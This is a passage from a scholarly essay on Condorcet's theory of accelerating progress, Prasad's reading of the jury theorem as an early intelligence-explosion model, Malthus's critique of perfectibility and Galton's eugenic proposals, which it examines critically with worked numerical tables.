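Condorcet's vocabulary makes this easy to miss. Baker's note to the *Sketch* explains that the French word *facultés* can mean either natural endowments, such as sight, or the powers people develop by using them. Baker translates the first as "faculties" and the second as "capacities". Schooling improves capacities. A child born in 1793 had no natural advantage over one born in 1693, and any other advantage depended on being taught. The process therefore involves accumulation and feedback, but not yet self-improvement.

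### One in fifty

Condorcet expected researchers to become more numerous as well as better trained. He estimated that even in the most enlightened countries, scarcely one in fifty naturally talented people receives the instruction needed to develop that talent. He thought universal schooling would reach many of the others, and greater prosperity would give more of them time to study. His estimate adds a figure to Turgot's argument about gold in a mine.

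According to Lukes and Urbinati, Turgot thought enlightenment came from individual geniuses, distributed evenly through history, whose ideas benevolent monarchs would spread from above, while Condorcet looked to public education and so democratised the idea of progress. They overstate the contrast a little, since Turgot also believed that education decides which geniuses achieve anything. But Condorcet went further than Turgot in explaining what people without genius could contribute.

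He thought they would contribute in two ways. Some sciences, such as mineralogy, botany, zoology and the study of weather, need many observations over a large area, so more observers would help them directly. Even in sciences that advance through solitary thought, Condorcet expected a larger number of people to make small improvements, which take no inventive power and occur to ordinary minds. Turgot, in comparing genius to gold in a mine, had considered only the contributions of geniuses.

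Condorcet also expected schooling to spread between countries. He predicted that nations coming late to the sciences would advance faster and more surely than Europe had, because they could learn from books what Europeans had discovered only through long trial and error. He took for granted that Europeans would be the teachers, and he expected some of the peoples he called savage to die out or merge with their neighbours.

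Condorcet also described an economic loop. Better science improves the "arts", by which he meant practical trades of every kind, and machines and looms then produce more with less labour. The resulting prosperity gives more people the leisure to study. Turgot had described much the same process starting from farming.

Most of these increases can happen only once, because the supply of untaught talent is finite in Condorcet's argument, as it was in Turgot's. If schools taught all fifty instead of one, and discoveries rose in the same proportion, two years could bring as many discoveries as a century had before. But such a reform raises only the constant a in the growth law. Schooling that spreads gradually because knowledge grows does count as feedback.

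### Tables and a universal language

Condorcet names two inventions that would help both research and teaching. One, which he calls "technical methods," is the art of arranging many objects in a systematic order, so that people can see at a glance how they are related and form new combinations from them. His main example is the table, which can show in a small space what would take volumes to explain, and can arrange isolated facts so that their general result becomes visible. People who have never learned the details of a subject can look them up in a table when they need them.

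This was a long-standing interest. Daston describes Condorcet as an enthusiast for tables that show the state of a whole science, and for the new chemical names, which list the elements in a compound. His manuscripts include many unfinished plans for universal languages, classification systems and legal contracts, all relying on working out combinations of basic elements.

The other invention is a universal language, a system of written signs for objects, for the relations between ideas, and for the operations of each science and trade. Condorcet modeled it on algebra, whose signs readers in every country understand whatever language they speak. Students would learn each sign together with the thing it stands for, and books would explain new signs using signs the students already knew.

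Condorcet wanted a scientific language of algebra-like signs partly because Latin had declined. In the eighth epoch, he weighs the effects of scholars writing in their own languages. More people in each country could read about the sciences, but fewer enlightened readers abroad could follow, and scientists had to spend more of their time learning languages. He thought keeping Latin would have been worse, because it would have divided society into those who understood the language of science and those who did not, and discovery would eventually have stopped, as he believed it had in the East. He expected the signs to be understood across countries, as Latin had been, without excluding the public, since people would learn them along with the science rather than beforehand.

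Condorcet claimed that this language would bring such precision to every subject that error would become "almost impossible", and every science would advance as surely as mathematics. He thought it could be used at once in many subjects, and that the main obstacle elsewhere would be the humiliating discovery of how few ideas people have that are precise and mean the same thing to everyone. This is a serious difficulty, because signs can record precise ideas but cannot supply them. He answered that the language would improve daily and cover more subjects as ideas became clearer. This would be another case of feedback, though it would work best in the sciences that were already most exact.

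Elsewhere, according to Daston, Condorcet warned that algebraic and logical formulas can spare the mind an effort it needs to make, so that people who rely on them lose the use of their natural powers and then the powers themselves. The warning comes from his manual for teaching arithmetic, in which he insisted that children should never just memorise the numbers from one to ten but should understand how each is made up. Lukes and Urbinati mention that he wrote a primer on counting while in hiding, so he was apparently worrying that formulas weaken the mind in the same months in which he praised a universal symbolic language. The two positions are compatible if pupils first learn what the signs mean, but that takes lesson time, which reduces the time that simpler proofs save.

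### What growth law does this imply?

Condorcet's introduction comes close to describing an equation for the growth of knowledge, though he doesn't give one. He writes that the state of the human mind at each instant depends on its state at the preceding instants and influences those that follow. In the eighth epoch, he proposes to measure a science by the number of truths it has discovered, and a nation's progress in that science by how many of its people know the leading truths, and by the number and nature of those truths. We can therefore write his loop with two quantities, the number of truths discovered (S) and the research capacity that schools supply (T).

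dS/dt = a S^p T

dT/dt = b S^r

Here a and b are positive constants. The exponent p measures how much existing knowledge helps a trained researcher, for example through better methods and notation. The exponent r measures how much existing knowledge helps to improve teaching. Dividing one equation by the other shows that, after a while, T grows as a fixed power of S. Substituting this power back into the equation for S gives the original growth law, with

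φ = (1 + p + r)/2

Condorcet's phrase "force and rapidity" implies that p is positive, and his claim that science improves teaching implies that r is positive too. If the schools never changed, there would be no loop, and φ would equal p.

| p | r | φ with unchanging schools | φ with the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

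The loop increases φ in every row of the table, but growth becomes hyperbolic only when p and r add up to more than 1, and Condorcet says nothing that determines their size. The yearly number of discoveries rises in every row, so every row fits his phrase about an influence whose action is "incessantly increased" and his statement that all the causes of improvement must acquire "an extent for ever increasing". In the introduction he says only that the future course of progress may be "more or less rapid".

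The model also leaves out two features of real schools, both of which make runaway growth less likely. The first is that T cannot rise forever by reaching more pupils. Once everyone with talent is at school, T can increase only if each pupil learns more, so the loop depends entirely on better teaching. If teaching also stopped improving, φ would fall back to p.

The other is delay, because a better textbook helps research only when the children who use it have grown up, perhaps twenty years later. Over any twenty-year period, the quality of newly trained researchers depends on discoveries made before the period began. So long as p is no more than 1, this rules out infinite knowledge at a finite date, because a finite number of past discoveries can improve teaching by only a finite amount. The growth rate could still keep rising, so progress could run away in the weaker sense. But each round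 of feedback through the schools would take about a generation, however much it achieved.

Condorcet's claims therefore imply acceleration, and they allow runaway growth but do not require it. He wanted to refute the idea that progress must stop, so he needed to show only that the yearly addition to knowledge would not dwindle away. An exponent well below 1 would have been enough.

### Where the loop could stall

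The most serious threat is the time it takes to learn what others already know. Condorcet promises that, however far science advances, people of equal genius will always reach its current state "at the same period of life". For this to hold, the amount a student can learn in a year must grow exactly as fast as the amount there is to learn.

A mathematician who begins serious study at ten and needs fifteen years to reach the limits of current knowledge starts original work at twenty-five. If the stock of mathematics doubles every fifty years and the amount a student can learn in a year doubles too, every later mathematician also starts at twenty-five. If yearly learning grows only as the stock to the power 0.8, the period of study grows as the stock to the power 0.2. After 250 years the stock is 32 times larger and study takes thirty years, so original work starts at forty. After 500 years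 the stock is 1,024 times larger and study takes sixty years, so original work starts at seventy.

A small shortfall in compression could therefore go unnoticed for generations but would eventually stop progress. Condorcet could not rule this out, and he simply states that the means of fitting more proofs into a smaller space "will equally advance". His tables would help, because a researcher can look up a result instead of learning it. Specialisation would help more, since a mathematician needs to reach the limits of only one branch. Condorcet knew that the sciences had divided, and used their division in Greece to mark the end of his fourth epoch, but he does not rely on it in his answer. Specialisation also makes people less likely to find the general laws that connect several branches, and his argument depends on people finding such laws.

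Politics could also interrupt the loop. Condorcet's sixth epoch describes such an interruption, in which the human mind falls rapidly from the height it had reached. Yet in the introduction he says that progress can never again go backwards while the earth and the solar system stay as they are, so he has to explain what changed between the fall of Rome and 1793.

His explanation is that knowledge had become more widely distributed. In the tenth epoch, he argues that the progress of the Greeks was lost on other nations because of poor communication between peoples and the domination of Rome. In the western Middle Ages, only priests could read Latin books, and they made little use of them. Printing ended such monopolies. According to Lukes and Urbinati, Condorcet saw it as the innovation that heralded irreversible mass enlightenment, because it spread truths without limit and let many people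 test them. In his theory, universal schooling therefore both produces more researchers and spreads knowledge among so many people and countries that no single disaster can destroy it.

This is a reasonable argument that people will not lose what they know. It is a much weaker argument that research will continue at speed, since a government can close academies and kill scholars without burning every book. Condorcet considers a new invasion of Asia by the Tartars, which might halt the advance there. He says "it may be shewn" that such an event is now impossible, but he gives no argument for this.

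The first critics drew the opposite lesson from the Revolution. Baker (2004), *On Condorcet's "Sketch"*, opens with an attack published in 1796 by the royalist Louis de Bonald, who called Condorcet's book the "apocalypse of this new gospel". Bonald thought it explained how men could coldly order the deaths of their fellow citizens for the benefit of future generations. This is unfair to Condorcet, who voted against executing the king and died as a fugitive from the Terror. But Bonald did identify a danger that Condorcet underrated, that people who believe in progress may themselves interrupt it.

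Condorcet was more alert to a danger inside the schools. Teaching passes on errors as efficiently as truths, so a feedback loop that depends on schools can also slow discovery. In the eighth epoch, he describes universities and elementary schools controlled by priests. Anyone who wanted to make discoveries first had to rebuild his own understanding, because he had already absorbed the most dangerous errors of his age. According to Daston, Condorcet believed that adults could seldom get rid of prejudices they had acquired in childhood. In the growth model, such teaching reduces T, and reduces it most when everyone has to attend school.

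Condorcet wanted public instruction to equip people to correct what they had learned. In a passage that Lukes and Urbinati quote, he says the goal of education is to make people able to judge and correct existing laws rather than admire them. He also thought that instruction should continue throughout life, so that adults would not slip back into ignorance. The acceleration he predicted therefore depends on governments being willing to pay for schools where pupils will learn to criticise the government.

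## Did Condorcet model an intelligence explosion?

Condorcet gave no equation when he described how the growth of knowledge accelerates. Prasad (2019), in *Nicolas de Condorcet and the First Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis*, argues that the mathematics is in Condorcet's 1785 treatise on voting, the *Essay on the Application of Analysis to the Probability of Majority Decisions*. Prasad claims that Condorcet was the first to model an intelligence explosion mathematically, to present history as accelerating, and to make predictions that writers on the subject repeated two centuries later.

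Prasad defines the hypothesis much more broadly than Good did, as the idea that "accelerating knowledge and technological growth radically changes humanity". Good's version requires machines that design better machines. Condorcet may therefore count as the first to propose the hypothesis under Prasad's definition but not under Good's.

### The jury theorem

The *Essay* contains a result now called Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose a group votes on whether a statement is true. Each voter has the same probability p of judging it correctly, votes honestly, and judges independently, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If p is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows.

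Three voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time show how this works. The chance that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216. The chance that exactly two are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.144, for each of the three possible pairs, which makes 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8 per cent of the time. As 1000-Word Philosophy's *Marquis de Condorcet’s Jury Theorem and Democracy* (2022) explains, we may multiply the probabilities only because the voters are independent, and we may add the cases because no two of them can happen together. For an odd number of voters n, the general formula is

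P = Σ [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k greater than n/2

where k is the number of voters who are right. It gives these probabilities of a correct majority:

| Voters | p = 0.4 | p = 0.51 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 51% | 60% | 70% |
| 11 | 25% | 53% | 75% | 92% |
| 101 | 2% | 58% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 1,001 | under 0.1% | 74% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
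| 10,001 | under 0.1% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The column for p = 0.4 shows the theorem in reverse. When voters are usually wrong, their majority is almost always wrong, and adding more voters makes the majority even more likely to be wrong.

Better voters also help far more than additional ones. Eleven people who are each right 70 per cent of the time do as well as about fifty who are each right 60 per cent. Urken, in *Grokking Condorcet’s 1785 Essai*, reports that Condorcet repeatedly ranks the competence of the voters above every other structural factor. Condorcet said that almost all his mathematical results agreed with what the simplest reasoning would have suggested.

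### Prasad's cycle

Prasad calls the approach to certainty "Condorcet's singularity" and describes it as half of a cycle. Slightly better or more numerous voters can make a group much more accurate. More accurate groups improve instruction, which raises p, and improve technology, which leads to better health and so to more voters. The larger and better-taught population then makes still more accurate decisions. Prasad includes scientific councils and public opinion as well as elections, since they also combine many people's judgments.

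Prasad thinks the theorem also explains much of Condorcet's politics. Condorcet wanted universal instruction, which raises p. He wanted people to vote by post instead of in large meetings, where factions could form and voters would stop thinking for themselves. He wanted to extend the vote regardless of race or sex, which raises n. Prasad thinks scholars missed the connection because the *Essay* still has no complete English translation, and points out that they were slow to notice other parts of Condorcet's work. The theory of elections revived only in the 1950s, after the economist Duncan Black read Condorcet. Scholars have indeed neglected the *Essay*, which Urken calls one of the most cited and least read works on voting.

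The amplification Prasad describes is also real, within limits. In a group of 101 voters, raising p from 50 to 51 per cent makes the majority 8 percentage points more accurate. If schools could produce that first improvement, and if more accurate decisions led to better schools, the early gains would be large. But raising p from 60 to 61 per cent adds less than one point, and from 70 to 71 per cent less than a hundredth of a point. Adding voters also soon stops mattering, as the table shows.

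### Certainty is a ceiling

The gains from adding voters shrink because a probability cannot exceed 1. Prasad's list of later theorists includes Ray Solomonoff, whose 1985 paper describes artificial intelligence approaching infinity in a finite time. In the jury theorem, by contrast, accuracy stays finite even as the number of voters goes to infinity. When Prasad writes that a majority's accuracy "quickly" approaches 1, the speed is measured per additional voter. The theorem does not involve time, so it has no growth rate that could rise.

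A defender could measure accuracy by the odds that the majority is right. With p = 0.6, these odds are about 3 to 1 for eleven voters and more than 40 to 1 for 101, and they grow without limit as voters are added. But odds of a million to one on a yes-or-no question are little more useful than odds of a thousand to one, because the voters still learn only whether one statement is true.

Growth of knowledge would therefore have to come from settling more statements. Prasad allows for this in an earlier paper, where an intelligence explosion requires a large number of beliefs to become much more probable in a short time. Suppose that a society votes on 100 statements a year. If the accuracy of its majorities rises from 60 per cent to certainty, the number of right answers a year rises from 60 to its maximum of 100. After that, knowledge grows by the same amount every year, which corresponds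 to φ = 0 in the growth law.

Reliability may matter more when conclusions depend on one another. If each step of an argument independently has a 95 per cent chance of being right, a twenty-step argument will be free of errors only 36 per cent of the time. If the chance is 99.9 per cent, the figure rises to 98 per cent. More accurate groups could therefore build much longer arguments, and this is the most promising version of the cycle.

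However, neither Condorcet nor Prasad makes this argument, and someone would still have to think of the steps, because a vote can only choose between answers already proposed. In the *Sketch*, discoveries come from individual researchers with better methods and training, and the theorem has no counterpart to them.

### A learning rule from 2017

In the earlier paper, *Back to the Future* (2017), Prasad concedes that the *Sketch* contains no quantitative model of acceleration, and supplies one. A fixed group votes on a series of statements and learns from each vote. After a correct majority decision, every voter's probability of being right, p, rises by a factor q greater than 1. After a mistaken decision it falls by the same factor, and a tie changes nothing. Prasad concludes that if the voters start out better than chance and q stays within certain bounds, their expected accuracy approaches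 1 as the votes continue, even though the population never grows.

The conclusion does not follow from the conditions as Prasad states them, because they stop q from being too large but let the gains shrink towards zero. Suppose that the first correct decision raises p by a twentieth of its value, the second by a fortieth, and so on, halving each time. If p starts at 0.6, it never gets past about 0.66, even if the majority is right every time. Good's chain of ever better machines has the same gap. A further condition that kept the gains from shrinking too fast would repair the result, but the voters' competence would still be approaching a ceiling. The rule is also Prasad's own addition. In Urken's description of the *Essay*, Condorcet treats competence as an independent variable and uses it to calculate how reliable the group will be. In that calculation, the group's success does not improve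 the voters.

### Shared schools and shared mistakes

The cycle also makes the theorem's assumptions harder to meet, including the assumption that people vote independently. Jurors confer before they vote, as 1000-Word Philosophy notes, and so do most voters. Suppose that 101 people belong to five parties of about equal size, and everyone votes as their party leader does. If each leader is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right 68 per cent of the time, because the group has only five independent opinions. If all 101 people voted independently, each with the same 60 per cent accuracy, the majority would be right 98 per cent of the time.

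Schools can have the same effect. Better teaching can raise p by making each pupil more likely to be right, but it can also reduce independence, because pupils who learn from the same books make the same mistakes. The theorem does not determine which effect is larger. Condorcet was aware of the general problem. According to Urken, the fourth part of the *Essay* deals with voters who influence one another, voters who act in bad faith, and relatives whose votes count as one.

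Condorcet was also aware that p may fall below one half. He writes in the ninth epoch of the *Sketch* that on some subjects the majority would probably decide "oftener in favour of error and mischief" than of truth. His remedy is for the majority to choose people whose judgment it prefers to its own. New science is likely to be a subject on which the majority errs. If Europeans had voted in 1600 on whether the earth moves, they would almost certainly have said no, and a larger electorate would have been even more likely to say no.

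### What the *Sketch* says about voting

Condorcet does not mention voting in the tenth epoch, where it would have belonged if he had thought that majority voting drives the growth of knowledge. He does recommend applying the calculus of probability to morals and politics, but his reason is that without counting and measuring we cannot tell which of two similar policies does more good.

Condorcet does describe the jury theorem in the ninth epoch, in words. He lists it among the achievements of the calculus of probability, alongside the testing of medical remedies and the credibility of witnesses. He writes that mathematicians can now calculate how likely different forms of voting are to give a correct result. A group can hold out for near certainty if a decision can wait, and otherwise accept the slightest balance of probability. He offers this as advice on making decisions and does not connect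 it with the speed of discovery.

Prasad anticipates the objection and gives three reasons for Condorcet's silence. Condorcet was writing for general readers, he was in hiding, and he had not solved the problem now called Condorcet's paradox. In the paradox, a third of the voters prefer x to y and y to z, a third y to z and z to x, and a third z to x and x to y. Majorities then prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The theorem deals with two alternatives and does not extend easily to three.

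The danger Condorcet was in may well explain his omissions, and the paradox may have made him cautious. But the ninth epoch shows that he had the theorem in mind while in hiding and could describe it to general readers in a few lines. He could have linked it to the progress of the sciences in one more sentence.

He also justifies majority rule differently in the *Sketch*. He argues that nobody can make common rules by his own judgment without subjecting other people's judgment to it, so the will of the majority is the only principle compatible with equality. This explains his views on the suffrage better than the theorem does. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of a thousand voters is wrong less than once in a million votes, so enfranchising millions more would add almost nothing to accuracy.

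Other evidence supports part of the cycle. *Condorcet et la mathématique sociale* describes a journal of social instruction, founded by Condorcet, Sieyès and Duhamel in June 1793, whose authors saw public instruction as the people's only means of choosing enlightened leaders, who would guide the progress of society. Lukes and Urbinati, in their *Editors' Introduction*, likewise connect the theorem with Condorcet's belief that enlightenment makes majority opinion more likely to be right. So Condorcet did think that schooling improves voters and that better voters improve government. But the mathematical model that goes from there to ever faster discovery is Prasad's. Condorcet therefore did not model an intelligence explosion even under the wide definition, because his theorem does not describe accelerating knowledge. It is even further from meeting Good's definition, since the voters do not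 design anything.

### Acceleration and prediction

The historical claim is more accurate under the wide definition, though the word "first" is still wrong. Condorcet does present progress as accelerating, but Turgot had done so in 1750 and Saint-Pierre had forecast a great acceleration in 1737, so the wide definition includes some of Condorcet's predecessors too. In the ninth epoch, Condorcet names Turgot, Richard Price and Joseph Priestley as the earliest important advocates of the infinite perfectibility of the human mind. The claim fails under Good's definition because faster discovery is not a growth in intelligence.

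Prasad also reads the *Sketch* as evidence that societies progress when they promote honesty, knowledge and independent thinking, and gives Athens, the Roman republic and the Italian city-states as examples. Athens fits this reading well, but Rome does not. Lukes and Urbinati note that Condorcet criticised the republic for its inequality and despotism. France fits worst, since Condorcet describes the country before the Revolution as "at once the most enlightened, and the least free".

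Prasad points to two of Condorcet's predictions, that human life will lengthen without a fixed limit and that human intelligence can be improved, and compares them with those of the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. Both are in the tenth epoch, and the claim holds under the wide definition. Prasad says that Kurzweil arrived at them independently, which makes Condorcet a precursor but not a source. Condorcet is much less sure about intelligence than about lifespan. He writes that we are "bound to believe" that average life will go on lengthening, but he presents the improvement of the intellect as a series of questions and calls his answers conjectures.

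Better minds, unlike longer life, are relevant to Good's definition because they would add the self-improvement missing from both the jury theorem and the loop between science and teaching. Condorcet expected minds to improve through education and inheritance, with parents passing on to their children the bodily organisation on which intellect depends.

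## Improving human beings themselves, and Malthus's objection

### Condorcet's last question

Near the start of his chapter on the future in *Future Progress of Man*, Condorcet names two ways human faculties might improve. People might acquire better instruments to strengthen and direct their faculties, or their "natural organization itself" might improve. Schools, tables and notation are instruments in this sense, like Bacon's ruler. He leaves the improvement of the natural organisation to his closing pages.

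Condorcet started from what he considered a general law of nature, that kinds of plants and animals can improve or deteriorate bodily. He called the capacity to improve "perfectibility". Baker explains in the note to his translation of Condorcet that the word suggests absolute perfection more strongly in English today than it did in eighteenth-century French. Condorcet meant that something could get better with no known limit.

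Condorcet argues that better medicine, food and housing, together with an end to both poverty and enormous wealth, would make people healthier and longer-lived. He takes breeds of domestic animals to suggest that parents could also pass on gains in strength and in the sharpness of their senses. He then extends the argument to the mind, reasoning that children inherit their parents' features and liability to certain illnesses, so they may also inherit the bodily organisation on which intellect depends. Education improves the intellect, and he thinks it probably modifies that organisation too. If so, children would inherit some of the benefit of their parents' education.

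Condorcet's evidence from animals supports selective breeding, but his argument needed the effects of training to pass to offspring. A breeder of racehorses chooses fast parents and does not expect training the mare to produce faster foals. Many naturalists of Condorcet's time believed that the effects of training were inherited, but biologists have since rejected the idea as a general account of heredity.

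If we grant him the mechanism, his chapter contains nearly all the parts of a self-improving process. Science improves teaching, teaching improves minds, and children inherit the improvement. He leaves out only the step in which people born with better minds advance science faster. He may have thought this obvious, but he says only that better natural faculties would make our hopes more certain and widen their scope. He also does not connect longer life with discovery, which would have strengthened his case. If mathematicians needed to study until forty and stopped work at sixty, twenty more years of vigour would double their careers.

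Such a circle does not necessarily accelerate. If every generation passed on the same small improvement, people would keep getting better, but at a constant rate. Good's argument requires an abler generation to improve the next one by more, or sooner, than its own parents improved it.

### Two meanings of "indefinite"

Condorcet claimed that human improvement was "indefinite", and he used the length of life to explain what he meant. Average life might increase forever towards a limit that it can never pass, or it might eventually exceed any length that anyone could name. He considered only the second case indefinite in the strictest sense, but he thought the first was indefinite "to us" if we could not say where the limit lies.

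Suppose that the average lifespan is 30 years and rises by 10 in the first century. In one series, each later century adds half as much as the century before. In the other, the second century adds 10/2 years, the third 10/3, the fourth 10/4, and so on.

| Centuries | Gains halve | Gains of 10, 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 … |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 47.5 | 48.3 |
| 4 | 48.8 | 50.8 |
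| 10 | 49.98 | 59.3 |
| 100 | just under 50 | 81.9 |
| 616 | just under 50 | 100 |

Average lifespan rises for ever in both columns. In the first it never reaches 50, while in the second it eventually passes any figure. The columns are identical for two centuries and less than a year apart after three, so people living then could not know which series they were in. Condorcet says that we are in the same position, because we know that the improvement will never stop but not whether it has a limit.

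Growth also slows in both columns. A quantity can eventually pass every limit even though each century adds less than the one before, as knowledge does in the growth law when φ is below 0. So even the stricter kind of indefinite improvement falls well short of runaway growth.

Condorcet was not always so careful. Early in the chapter he writes that nature "has fixed no limits to our hopes", and in July 1793 he called the human race "infinitely perfectible", a phrase Lukes and Urbinati quote in their *Editors' Introduction*. Anyone who read those sentences without the distinction would have thought he was promising endless improvement.

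### Sheep, carnations and cabbages

The English clergyman and economist Thomas Malthus read him that way. Malthus is famous for arguing that population tends to outgrow the supply of food, but in the ninth chapter of the first edition of *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), he sets that argument aside and attacks organic perfectibility directly.

Malthus first argues that the natural length of human life has shown no lasting increase since reliable records began, although climate, diet and habits make lives longer or shorter. If someone replies that the world is still too young for a change to show, he answers that science would then be impossible, because any wild conjecture would be as good as Newton's theory. He says that people who predict a change without any sign of it might as well predict that the moon will hit the earth tomorrow. Condorcet had opened his own chapter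 with the same principle, that nature's laws are constant, but he applied it to the tendency of species to improve, whereas Malthus applied it to the fact that everyone dies.

Malthus then argues that a limit can exist even if nobody knows where it is. Cattle breeders had told him that one can breed as far as one likes, because some offspring always have their parents' desirable qualities to a greater degree. Breeders of Leicestershire sheep wanted small heads and legs, and if this maxim were true, they could go on until the heads and legs had dwindled almost to nothing. Malthus considers this absurd and concludes that there must be a limit. He cannot say where it is, but he is sure that no sheep will ever have a head as small as a rat's.

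Malthus makes the same point about flowers. Gardeners had greatly enlarged the carnation, and he says it would be presumptuous to claim to have seen the largest one possible, but that no carnation will ever be as big as a large cabbage. Someone might reply that a flower of that size would fall over. He answers that we know this only from experience of how weak carnation stalks are, and that we know just as plainly from experience that the human body wears out.

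Malthus's reasoning is sound. We can show that something has a limit without knowing exactly where the limit is, as long as we can name one value it cannot pass. Malthus distinguishes progress whose limit is "undefined" from progress that is unlimited.

But Condorcet had already drawn this distinction. If carnations grew a little in every generation but never reached the size of a cabbage, their growth would be indefinite in his weaker sense. Malthus's summary obscures this. He describes the weaker sense as a constant approach to "an unlimited extent", which is close to Condorcet's own confusing phrase, but omits Condorcet's explanation that life may approach a bound but never pass it. He then treats "indefinite, in Mr Condorcet's acceptation" as meaning unlimited. Condorcet could have accepted the examples of the sheep and the carnation without giving up anything he had said about the two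 senses.

Condorcet's distinction protects his claim from Malthus's examples, but it leaves him with no reason to expect the improvement to be large, and his closing pages depend on that expectation. If improvement may be indefinite only in the weaker sense, it may be approaching a limit that is very near. Average life might rise for ever from 30 years towards 31, and human intellect might be improving just as little.

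Condorcet and Malthus were each partly right about length of life. Average life expectancy in western Europe has more than doubled since 1798, largely because far fewer children die of infectious diseases, which Condorcet expected medicine to end. The age at which healthy people die of old age has risen much less. Nobody is known to have lived longer than Jeanne Calment, who died in France in 1997 at 122.

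Malthus's argument is weaker when applied to intellect. He could say that a carnation would never grow as large as a cabbage, but he could not name a level that intelligence would never reach, because nobody had tried to breed for it. His argument puts the burden of proof on Condorcet without showing that a ceiling exists. He also distrusted the hope of improving intellect because he thought great recent discoveries had made people giddy, and they confused subjects in which progress was certain with subjects in which nobody could show any. The sciences had plainly advanced since 1600, but that was no evidence that people were born more intelligent.

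Malthus thought selective breeding might improve human beings. He believed size, strength, beauty, complexion and perhaps long life were partly heritable, though he doubted that intellect was. But he thought the practice would never become general, because it would mean "condemning all the bad specimens to celibacy". He joked that the only serious attempt he knew of was by the Bickerstaffs, a comic family from the *Tatler* magazine, who had improved their line through a marriage to a milkmaid.

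### Galton's galaxy of genius

Bury points out that belief in endless discovery assumes we will not soon reach a point "beyond which the human intellect is unqualified to pass". Condorcet had hoped to compress knowledge, but Francis Galton, an English scientist and half-cousin of Charles Darwin, wanted more capable minds. In *Hereditary Talent and Character* (1865), he wrote that people's natural abilities were no greater than in semi-barbarous times, while the conditions they had to master had become vastly more complex. He added that the foremost minds of his day seemed to "stagger and halt under an intellectual load too heavy for their powers", and that the country needed abler statesmen, thinkers and inventors.

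Galton counted relatives in biographical dictionaries to show that ability runs in families. One select list named 605 notable people who lived between 1453 and 1853, and he found 102 relationships among them. About 330 of the 605 had distinguished themselves in science and literature. He estimated that Europe had educated more than a million students over the same period, so only about one in 3,000 had become eminent in those fields. Yet 51 people on the list had distinguished relatives, and he concluded that talent passes from parents to children.

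The figures show that eminence clusters in families, but not why. Galton partly recognised this problem, conceding that sons of the powerful have an easier start in politics and the army. He therefore turned to science and literature, where he thought they had no favour "beyond the advantage of a good education". Condorcet's argument rested entirely on that advantage. If only one talented person in fifty received proper instruction, as Condorcet estimated, educated people would cluster in a few families, and so would eminence, even if natural talent were spread evenly across families.

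Galton also rejected Condorcet's suggestion that parents might pass on the improvements education had made in them. He found no evidence that old soldiers' sons learned drill any faster than other men's sons, and he was assured that fishermen's sons were as seasick on their first voyage as anyone else. He concluded that if parents pass on acquired habits at all, the effect is hardly traceable. Schooling would then have to start afresh with every child, and the only way to improve inherited ability would be to influence who has children.

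Francis Galton imagined a Utopia in which the state holds a yearly examination for young men of twenty-five and young women of twenty-one. A trustee reads out the names of the ten best men and proposes a bride for each. Couples who accept marry in Westminster Abbey, receive £5,000, and have their children raised and educated at public expense. If people spent a twentieth as much on improving the human race as they spend on breeding horses and cattle, he wrote, "what a galaxy of genius might we not create!" He thought the men and women of his day would look like stray dogs beside the people such a program could produce.

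He worked out a second scheme in numbers. Divide the young into two castes of equal size, A chosen for its gifts and B "the refuse", and let them marry only among themselves. Encourage A to marry early and B late, so that couples in A raise rather more than two and a half children and couples in B rather fewer than one and a half. Taking the figures as 2⅔ and 1⅓ reproduces his result that B falls to a third of the population in one generation. If A's average ability is 110 on some scale and B's is 90, and children resemble their own caste, the population changes like this:

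| Generation | Share of B | Average ability | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 | – |
| 1 | 33% | 103.3 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 20% | 106 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 11% | 107.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 6% | 108.8 | 1.0 |

The ratio of A to B grows exponentially, doubling every generation, but average ability only approaches 110. This is Condorcet's weaker kind of indefinite improvement. Getting past 110 would require selecting repeatedly within A, for as long as heritable differences remained. Galton believed that this could go a long way. He saw no "known limit", a phrase Malthus had warned about, to the intellectual and moral grandeur that aristocratic families could reach by marrying for it.

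*Hereditary Genius* (1869), the book that grew out of these articles, opens with the claim that judicious marriages over several generations could produce "a highly-gifted race of men". A reviewer in The Spectator that November accepted that some qualities pass from parent to child but denied that genius does, since nobody expects Shelley's son to be another Shelley. Galton had already answered this objection in 1865, arguing that men of genius married more or less at random, which left half of the inheritance to chance. Even so, by his count, 8 percent of the sons of distinguished men rivalled their fathers.

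Galton never says that an abler generation would improve the next one faster, though his writings contain the pieces of that argument. The children of his Utopia would become "eminent servants of the State", and so presumably its trustees. In a passage of his 1869 book quoted in Popular Science Monthly's *Francis Galton*, he says that each generation has "enormous power" over the natural gifts of those that follow, and a duty to investigate how far that power extends. More intelligent people would be better investigators, and might discover laws of heredity that he admitted nobody yet knew. When he does mention speed, in *Entwürfe zu einer Fortpflanzungs-Hygiene*, the German version of a later essay, he writes that human beings can do quickly and kindly what nature does slowly and without mercy.

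Even if Galton had closed the loop, improvement would have been very slow. If selection raised ability by 2 per cent in each generation, ability would take 35 generations to double, or nearly 900 years at 25 years per generation. Better trustees might choose more accurately, but they could not make children grow up sooner. Galton even thought that the ablest minds had the longest boyhoods, so success might lengthen the time between generations.

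Galton also noticed a problem that Good later addressed in his proviso about docility. He thought nobody had bred dogs for general intelligence because very clever dogs make poor servants. They run off on errands of their own, refuse to follow anyone down a tedious road, and show contempt for a sportsman who misses. He did not ask whether people bred for genius would keep obeying the examiners.

### Renan's manufactured gods

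The French historian Ernest Renan imagined a far greater change in *Dialogues philosophiques* (Renan, 1876), where he gives his speculations to invented speakers and labels the boldest "Dreams". In these, one speaker, Théoctiste, describes a learned elite that rules the world by terror because only its members know how to use the weapons science has given them. Another, Eudoxe, objects that no brain would be strong enough for so much knowledge and power.

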